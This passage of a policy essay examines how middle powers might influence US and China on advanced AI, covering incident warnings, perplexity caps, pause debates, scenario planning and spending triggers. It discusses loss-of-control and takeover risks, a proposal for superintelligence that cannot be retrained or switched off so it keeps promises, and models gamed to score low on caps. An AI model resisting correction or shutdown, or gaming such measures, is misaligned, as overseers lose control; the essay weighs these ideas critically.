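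After the Hugging Face break-in, the EU relied on company blog posts for information. To avoid this, middle powers could begin with an AI version of the nuclear accident warning convention that followed Chernobyl. A government that learned of a serious AI incident at one of its companies would have to warn any country that might be affected, perhaps within 24 hours. It would not have to give others access to a laboratory or reveal how a model works. The United States might refuse to join now and change its mind after a worse incident. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout, but it signed the warning convention five months later.

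## Can smaller powers help the United States and China agree on limits?

No international body can limit the most advanced AI unless the United States and China accept it, so smaller countries that want limits have to influence those two governments. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) gives them a reason to try. It finds three likely outcomes if countries fail to agree on limits while AI takes over most AI research: one superpower permanently dominates the world, a superpower that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader, or people lose control of AI.

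### Why the race ends badly in this model

In the model, the superpowers race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The key assumption is that whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. The leader's advantage then keeps growing until it becomes overwhelming military power, and a rival that sees this coming has one last chance to attack. The risk of losing control of the AI depends on the separate assumption that developers build superintelligence before they can reliably control it.

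A middle power cannot make itself safe in any of these outcomes. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by withholding supplies, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would replace them within "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but nobody could say exactly which research would trigger their use, and the country would have no smaller step to take first. The remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager".

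Suppose the country thinks its patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race. It also thinks the patron has an 80 per cent chance each of keeping control of its AI, of avoiding a major war and of respecting the country's independence afterwards. The chance of all four is then only about 31 per cent.

The result depends most on the assumption that the lead keeps growing. RAND simulated competing blocs, tracking how advanced their AI was, how widely they used it and how much hardware and capital they had. Under some conditions the gap grew irreversibly, and under others the rivals converged. If they converge, no country wins outright and a trailing power has less reason to attack. Open-weight models have stayed within about four to eight months of the leading models so far, which fits convergence better than a growing gap, but that could change once AI does most of the research.

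A trailing power would also have to notice the danger in time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably detect an American programme that was automating AI research, but might fail to predict the consequences. A rival that did notice could try sabotage before risking war.

The model makes no detailed forecast for the case where AI progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. It still describes risks from new weapons, mass manipulation, and countries losing bargaining power as foreign companies automate their economies. A treaty on superintelligence would do little to reduce these risks.

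The government of at least one middle power, Canada, has looked at similar scenarios. Its Privy Council Office co-hosted a project with the Canadian think tank CIGI, whose resulting paper, *AI National Security Scenarios*, includes superpower war, tyranny by a single actor and loss of control among the risks.

### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. That would make an accidental conflict less likely, but it would not limit what companies build.

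Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement. In 2024, by contrast, the White House said in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

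An unwritten agreement is hard to enforce, and the two sides may not mean the same thing by "involved". Gideon Rachman judged that "nothing of significance was agreed" at the wider summit, which also included Russia (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### What the companies have proposed

American companies have been more specific. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Developers would promise not to go below a certain score until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much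 smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw problems with basing a limit on perplexity. Companies measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss many improvements and encourage companies to put more effort into the second stage.

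The limit is also easy to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit. They want AI development to slow down and think the limit would help, but less than other proposals.

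Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap might slow progress. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, general capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which is uncertain, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap.

No Chinese company has taken part in this exchange. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese ones kept theirs, a six-month American lead would disappear in about a year. The lead might last longer because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Even so, few American politicians would accept a cap that applied only to American companies.

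### Who would lose more from a pause?

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that even an equal pause for both countries would hurt the United States more. The United States has bet heavily on reaching advanced AI first, while China could use the time to improve its chips and spread existing AI through its economy. China would therefore have to offer something else in return, which Leicht thinks would be even harder to obtain than America's consent to a pause.

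Supporters of a halt reply that winning the race may be worth less than it seems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give the United States decisive power over China, China has a strong reason to race too or to attack first, and both countries will take more risks with safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a superpower's interests if losing control of AI would harm it more than it expects to benefit from dominance.

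An invented example shows how this works. Suppose winning is worth 100 points to a superpower and losing costs it 100. The chance of a catastrophe that harms both is 10 per cent if one country races and 15 per cent if both do. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. A superpower can then expect these results:

| | Catastrophe costs 500 points | Catastrophe costs 1,000 points |
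|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival stops | +40 | −10 |
| It stops, its rival races | −140 | −190 |
| Both race | −75 | −150 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 500 points, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so an agreement would need penalties of more than 40 points. If the loss is 1,000 points, each country prefers to stop as long as it is sure that the other has stopped. The agreement then mainly needs reliable verification, which smaller countries might be able to help with.

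Leicht is in effect objecting that stopping together would give the United States a score below zero. If that score were −30, the United States would race even in the second case. He and supporters of a halt therefore disagree partly about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, which no model of this kind can settle.

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's AI. Some critics fear that countries outside the agreement would overtake its members. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories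 and cloud services could detect and deter such attempts.

This reply deals with outsiders, but it only partly addresses Leicht's worry about China, which would be a member. The limits would stop China from using better chips for larger training runs, but China could still use the chips in its economy and be in a stronger position when the agreement ended. In the version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

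Leicht would prefer a narrower ban on closed loops in which AI systems build better AI systems with no people involved. He thinks a "superintelligence ban" is too vague to apply, and that governments would find it nearly impossible to monitor AI that improved itself ever faster. The idea has a good chance of support because Kaplan also wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight, and Burnham has called it a dangerous tipping point. But a company could have one engineer approve thousands of AI-written changes a day and claim that this counts as oversight. A useful ban would have to specify what people must check and understand before the next model is trained. It would also disappoint supporters of a halt, because people could still build superintelligence slowly and lose control of it.

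A pause would give most smaller countries more time to retrain workers and protect hospitals, and it would let cheap models catch up with the best ones. But these countries would wait longer for new medicines, and they might have to give up plans for a frontier model of their own. An AI treaty written by two superpowers could also be as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear powers. Smaller countries should ask for guaranteed access to the permitted models in return for signing.

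### Hosting the talks

The United States and the Soviet Union met in Helsinki in 1969 for their first talks on limiting nuclear missiles, and the talks later alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Finland and Austria hosted the talks as neutral countries, but the superpowers decided the terms.

In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling AI after its release. It identifies topics on which competitors would all gain from cooperation, such as better ways to measure risk. The Astralis Foundation cites the consensus as an example of a middle power making AI safer. It shows that a small country can get researchers from rival powers to agree on research priorities,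 but getting their governments to agree on limits is much harder.

Britain is trying to bring the governments together. In September 2026 Burnham presented the country as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

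- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a much smaller forum than the AI summits, but it works by consensus, so either superpower could block the compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the support of both superpowers. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. China may also doubt that a close American ally is neutral, especially since the White House was able to interrupt the British institute's access to new models in September. Singapore or Switzerland might be a more acceptable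 host for the most sensitive talks.

### Checking and drafting

Smaller countries have done better at developing ways to check compliance with an agreement. In 1976, after a proposal by Sweden, an international group of scientists in Geneva began studying how to detect secret nuclear tests from vibrations in the ground. They spent two decades improving and testing their methods, which became the basis for the monitoring network of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests.

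Getting permission to inspect was harder. In 1986 Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet Union was interested, but the United States was not.

Middle powers could follow Sweden's example by testing verification methods in their own data centres now. An institute trusted by both sides could keep a secret collection of text and use it to measure the perplexity of each company's models. That would make the scores easier to compare, though companies would still have to give the institute access and could train models to score badly.

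Small countries can also make the first proposal for an agreement. Ireland began pressing the UN in 1958 for a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted one in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Ireland's idea succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union both came to want it, and they wrote most of the treaty themselves.

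Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. A smaller, more immediate task would be to write a one-page version of what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed about military decisions, specifying which decisions it covers and what a human has to do. If both governments meant what Bessent said, they would give up little by signing it.

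### Applying pressure without a superpower

In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has joined it, and the treaty gives them little practical reason to.

The researchers who developed the 2025 model have since designed an AI agreement with stronger penalties. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country carried on with dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions and eventually isolate its economy. In the most extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence. Each superpower would have a reason to join before its rival, because the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone.

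The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than enough GDP but less than 10 per cent of the world's people. They would need India or several other large countries to join, many of which have more urgent problems than superintelligence.

The penalties would also hurt the members, who would lose access to much of the best AI and risk American retaliation. As with a joint frontier model, the United States could tempt members to leave, and the first version of the plan did not address this. If Washington believed superintelligence was only two years away, it might accept almost any economic loss to build it first. The plan would therefore have to work early, before most governments are worried enough to accept the harm to themselves.

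### Committing first

Countries can also accept limits themselves before asking others to. In 1967 Latin American countries, led by Mexico, signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. By 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers had promised in a binding protocol not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. New Zealand had less success when it turned away nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships in the 1980s. The United States suspended its defence commitments to New Zealand and did not change its nuclear weapons policy.

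A country with no frontier developer gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence, so the promise is unlikely to impress Washington or Beijing. Britain could do more. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban on closed loops would affect a leading developer, at least until Google moved the work elsewhere. But the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids driving research abroad, but it leaves Britain asking others to accept rules it has not yet accepted itself.

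### AI that refuses to attack

Davidson's plan, written for Forethought, has a second stage in case middle powers cannot keep enough economic and military strength to protect themselves. If the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance, these powers would first demand a slowdown. Davidson thinks the United States might refuse, particularly if it believed its AI was safe, and that a slowdown would only postpone the problem. So the middle powers would also demand that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

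An ordinary promise would be much weaker. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded. Davidson wants the AI itself to keep the promise, whoever is president. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. In return for the promise, other countries would cooperate with it economically and leave its data centres alone.

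He raises two serious objections himself. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy its data centres. The country would permanently hand military and political power to AI, which many Americans would consider insane. The promise also conflicts with the first part of the Manchester Compact, that people can step in when AI goes wrong, because nobody could fix the AI if it had a dangerous flaw.

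Other countries would also struggle to verify the promise. They would need to know not only how the United States trained the AI, but also that Americans and their other AI systems could never overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks control would more realistically pass to the AI gradually, with no clear point at which humans can no longer take it back. That seems especially dangerous, since a government could pass that point without deciding to.

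Davidson's more modest demands are better. Middle powers could ask the United States to publish the rules it gives to powerful AI systems used in government, and to design military AI to obey international law. American forces already have to follow the laws of war, so the second request would extend an existing requirement to their AI systems. A future president could still change the design, but if the rules were public, allies would be more likely to notice. Like Leicht, Davidson advises middle powers to start bargaining early.

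## How can a government plan without knowing how fast AI will advance?

Davidson and Leicht both tell middle powers to start bargaining early, but that means committing before anyone knows how capable AI will become. A government may act too late if it waits for better forecasts, or spend billions on the wrong thing if it trusts a single one. Many planners therefore use scenarios, describing several different futures, asking how each policy would work in each of them, and looking for policies that do reasonably well in all.

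British officials built their first set of AI scenarios in 2023. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how countries would treat each other, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and job losses stay within certain sectors. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race. The scenarios assume no action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and consider its effects. The office gives no probabilities and expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

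### Speed and the frontier premium

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sort futures by how fast the best models improve and how large the frontier premium is. They call the four resulting worlds Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. A few American companies use their computing power to pull ahead, and they stop rivals from training cheaper models on their models' answers. The United States can then keep the best models for itself, and it has a reason to because they are so useful for cyberattacks and war. Allied government agencies might get some access, but the public would get very little. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some middle powers is to control something the United States needs, such as a step in the chip supply chain.

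Other combinations call for different priorities. If progress is slow but the best models stay well ahead, a country has time to negotiate and can buy the best models only for tasks that need them. If progress is fast but cheap copies soon follow, almost everyone, including criminals, has access, and the hard part is adapting firms, schools and cyber defences quickly enough. Slow progress with cheap copies close behind is the easiest case, because a country can buy cheap models and concentrate on using them well.

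At the end of 2026, the world looks closest to the fast, small-gap case, because progress is fast and open-weight models are four to eight months behind the frontier, though that could change. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that the speed of progress and the size of the gap are linked, since progress that depends on ever more compute would also favour the country with the most chips.

They conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those most dangerous for middle powers. They cite Taiwan's investment in chips in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s as early bets that succeeded. But successful bets are easy to identify in hindsight. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers for artificial intelligence, and industry barely used the results.

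Choosing a different pair of variables can also change the advice. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) asks whether AI models become interchangeable and how much capital a developer needs. In his "Brent Crude AI" world, models are as interchangeable as oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them. A country could then buy from several suppliers without much worry, but it would be unwise to found its own AI developer.

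### Twenty policies for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations looked for policies that would help the EU whichever future arrived. It used five scenarios from its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In Plateau, progress slows and Europe narrows the gap. In Big AI, progress continues but a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger pushes governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate their own development.

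Seven of the Centre's staff assessed more than forty policies. They marked each from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, judged how it would do in each future, and picked their ten favourites. The Centre kept twenty. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a significant risk of harm in some future, or thought its value depended heavily on which future arrived. Three of the twenty show how much the scores vary:

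| Policy | Urgency | Political feasibility | Difficulty | Futures where it is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More public money for AI safety science | 3 | 3 | 1 | Arms Race |
| A single EU capital market | 3 | 1 | 3 | Big AI, Arms Race |
| A CERN for AI | 2 | 2 | 3 | Arms Race, Diplomacy |

The Centre thinks all three would still be useful in Plateau. Safety research scores best, partly because the EU already has bodies that can award grants quickly. A single capital market would make it easier for European savings to reach start-ups. By the Centre's figures, American pension funds put 1.9 per cent of their assets into venture capital, and EU funds put in 0.018 per cent. But the EU has been working on this reform since 2015, so calling it urgent may not achieve much.

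Since its 2025 blueprint, the Centre has also lowered its hopes for a CERN for AI. It now thinks Europe is unlikely to match the best American and Chinese developers, and wants the institution mainly to make advanced AI trustworthy.

The Centre says the scores are rough. All seven evaluators work for the organisation that designed the CERN for AI. They judged each policy separately, yet the Centre warns governments against adopting only some of them, because the policies depend on each other. Its conclusion lists chip leverage and simpler digital rules among the measures that cannot wait, although both scored only 2 out of 3 for urgency.

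### Choosing the policy with the least regret

A government still has to choose when one policy is best in one future and poor in another. It could pick the policy whose worst mistake would be smallest. In this example the scores are invented, and higher is better:

| | Fast progress, large gap | Slow progress, large gap | Fast progress, small gap | Slow progress, small gap | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
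| Import AI | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Use chokepoints to secure access | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Build a joint frontier model | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one in the same world. With fast progress and a large gap, the joint model scores 8 and importing scores 2, so importing has a regret of 6. The joint model does worst with slow progress and a small gap, because its members have paid heavily for something that other countries get cheaply. Chokepoints are the best choice in only one world, but their regret is never more than 2, so a government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose them.

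This result depends on the leverage working. Suppose the United States retaliates with tariffs, so that chokepoints score 1 instead of 6 under fast progress and a large gap. Their largest regret then rises to 7, and importing becomes the best choice because its largest regret is only 6. A country should therefore be fairly confident that it could withstand American retaliation before it builds its plans around a chokepoint.

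The method also leaves out how likely each world is. If all four are equally likely, chokepoints average 6.5 points, importing 5.25 and the joint project 4.25. If the leverage fails, chokepoints drop to 5.25 and tie with importing. With the original scores, the joint project has the best average only if the government thinks fast progress with a large gap is more than about 65 per cent likely, assuming the other three worlds are equally likely.

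### A Draghi report for AGI

For a RAND Europe study, Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 English-language sources. They asked whether European governments understand what is happening at the frontier of AI, how strong Europe's position in the AI supply chain is, and whether its policies would hold up if AGI arrived. They found serious weaknesses in all three areas.

Europe is short of investment as well as compute and talent. Negele and colleagues put EU start-ups' share of the world's AI venture funding at 6 per cent, though the Centre for Future Generations cites 12 per cent for early 2024. Europe's AI programmes are split among several Commission departments and 27 national governments, with little coordination. The EU often needs consensus to respond to a geopolitical crisis, and defence and intelligence remain largely national matters.

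Negele and colleagues want the Commission president to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" because they think the EU needs to agree on the main choices before it spends heavily. The report would cover how Europe can gain from AGI while staying sovereign, prepare its societies for rapid change, and help keep the world stable. A lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would work independently with a small team, finish in about six months and present the results to the EU's national leaders. They take Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as their model.

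Deadlines for government studies of AI matter because a slow study can miss important developments. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a Dutch government advisory council spent three and a half years on a 500-page study of AI and public values that did not mention large language models.

The Commission has since acted on some of the gaps by opening bidding for the AI gigafactories and starting to enforce the rules on the largest models. In January 2026 von der Leyen also promised an optional set of EU-wide company rules that would let founders register a business online within 48 hours. These measures may all be useful, but a finance minister cannot use them to work out how much more to spend if AGI seems likely in 2030 rather than 2040.

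Draghi's report shows that a prestigious author is not enough to get recommendations implemented. A year after it was published, the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, found that the EU had fully carried out 43 of the 383 recommendations it counted, or about 11 per cent. That count gives a minor rule change the same weight as creating a single capital market, and large reforms take longer than a year. Still, at that rate the EU would complete about two of the Centre's twenty policies in a year, and the Centre says that "partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results". An AGI report would probably achieve more with a short list of proposals, each with a budget, a deadline and an official responsible for it.

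### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031*, a scenario published in summer 2026, tries to persuade politicians with a story in which Europe comes to depend so heavily on foreign AI that it can no longer protect its own interests. The main remedy it proposes is to build many more data centres in Europe.

Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies how governments make foreign policy with inconclusive evidence, replied in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*. She shares the frustration with European inaction but thinks the story hides its assumptions. One is that data centres would protect Europe even though the leading AI companies would still be American. Another is that building them would not speed up dangerous AI development, or that this would not matter. She sketches another plausible story, in which cheap copies of the best models appear so quickly that losing access to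 the originals does little damage. In Carnegie's terms, the two stories differ on the frontier premium.

A commenter defended the scenario as a warning rather than a detailed analysis, and argued that Europe cannot do much about concentrated power unless it has some power of its own. Weiler agreed that stories can prompt action, but answered that the remedy has side effects, since American companies might own many of the new data centres and press for weaker environmental and labour standards. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Caffarra (2026) is much harsher, and argues that tying European industry to American AI companies would only deepen Europe's dependence.

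The case for data centres is strongest when Europeans control them, because they could run open-weight models if Europe lost access to foreign models, and would still be useful if the most advanced models turned out to offer only a small advantage. A data centre that an American company owns and runs offers much less protection.

### Deciding in advance when to act

Governments can postpone some spending and still be prepared if they agree on triggers in advance. A trigger is a measurable event that releases money or powers as soon as it happens, so ministers do not have to start debating whether to release them in the middle of a crisis.

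AI laws already use triggers to impose duties on companies. The EU, for example, applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Triggers for public spending have precedents outside AI. The United States automatically extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, offers governments drought insurance that pays out based on satellite rainfall data, so that help can arrive before people go hungry.

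A middle power could set similar triggers for AI. These are only illustrations:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models fall 12 months behind the best closed ones on the government's own tests, two quarters in a row | The government releases money for frontier access in cyber defence and research |
| Another country blocks a model that public services use for more than seven days | Hospitals and power companies get emergency funds to run their backup models |
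| Revenue from taxes on wages falls 5 per cent below forecast while company profits rise | Unemployment benefits last longer, and the finance ministry must propose new taxes |

A trigger can fail by measuring the wrong thing. During Malawi's 2016 drought, African Risk Capacity used a computer model set up for a slower-ripening maize than farmers actually grew. The model therefore showed too little damage to justify a payment, even though millions of people needed food. The agency corrected the mistake and paid about $8 million, but months late. A trigger based on public AI tests could mislead similarly, because open models do better on public questions than on private ones.

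AI can also pass a threshold before a government is ready. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that leading models complete in about half of their attempts. In the estimates cited by the Government Office for Science, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. If a government had set a trigger at 40 hours that February, AI would have reached it by about July on the same trend, in less time than many parliaments take to pass a budget.

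Triggers are a poor way to start anything that takes years to build. A large German data centre needs about 42 months from approval to operation, so a government that approved one only when the gap widened would get it far too late. A joint frontier project, for which Leicht budgets about $500 billion over four years, would also come too late. A government could instead prepare the site, permits and grid connection now, and buy the chips only if the trigger is met.

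The most important event, a company automating its AI research, may be impossible to see from outside. If the company does this with a model it has not released, a middle power will find out only if the company, the American government or a whistleblower discloses it. Access to unreleased models, such as the UK institute has, would help, but a government also needs reports on how companies use AI in their own research.

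Ministers may also refuse to act when a trigger is met. The EU's rules allow it to discipline euro countries whose budget deficits exceed 3 per cent of GDP, but when France and Germany broke the limit in 2003, EU finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against them. Setting money aside by law is safer than promising to act, though a later parliament can still take the money back.

### Are robust plans too timid?

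Policies chosen because they suit every future may be too weak for the worst one. The Centre's method makes this likely, because it leaves out measures that help in only one future or face strong political opposition. A legal power to shut down data centres running AI that nobody can control would be vital in Takeoff but almost useless in Plateau, so the method might exclude it.

This matters most if falling behind can become permanent, as it does in some of RAND's simulations. The invented scores above understate this danger because 6 and 8 are so close. Suppose that, with fast progress and a large gap, only the joint project saved a country from permanent subjection, and the government scored that outcome at −20. Importing and chokepoints would then each have a regret of 28, and the joint project would clearly be the best choice.

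But if the project failed in that world and also ended in subjection, all three policies would be equally bad there, and chokepoints would again have the smallest regret. The danger of the worst case is therefore a good argument for an expensive project only if the project has a real chance of preventing it. A government can more easily justify a few cheap measures for that case alone, such as drafting emergency laws and practising how to shut down a data centre.

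### What about today's needs?

Preparing for AGI also takes money and attention from existing problems, but this is a weak objection to the cheapest measures. The UK AI Security Institute's £60 million a year is about what the health service in England spends in three hours. Half of the Centre's twenty policies are not specific to AI, and some of these, such as cheaper energy and a better capital market, would help Europe even if AI stopped improving.

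The objection is much stronger against buying large numbers of chips. They last about four years, so a government that bought them for AGI in 2030 would have replaced them twice before it needed them if AGI arrived in 2040. The objection is stronger still in countries where many people lack electricity. Skilled officials are scarce everywhere, and a ministry that assigns its best engineers to AGI planning may have nobody left to fix its existing computer systems. A government can limit this conflict by giving the same team both jobs, since engineers who replace a hospital's outdated software can also make sure the new software works with more than one AI supplier.
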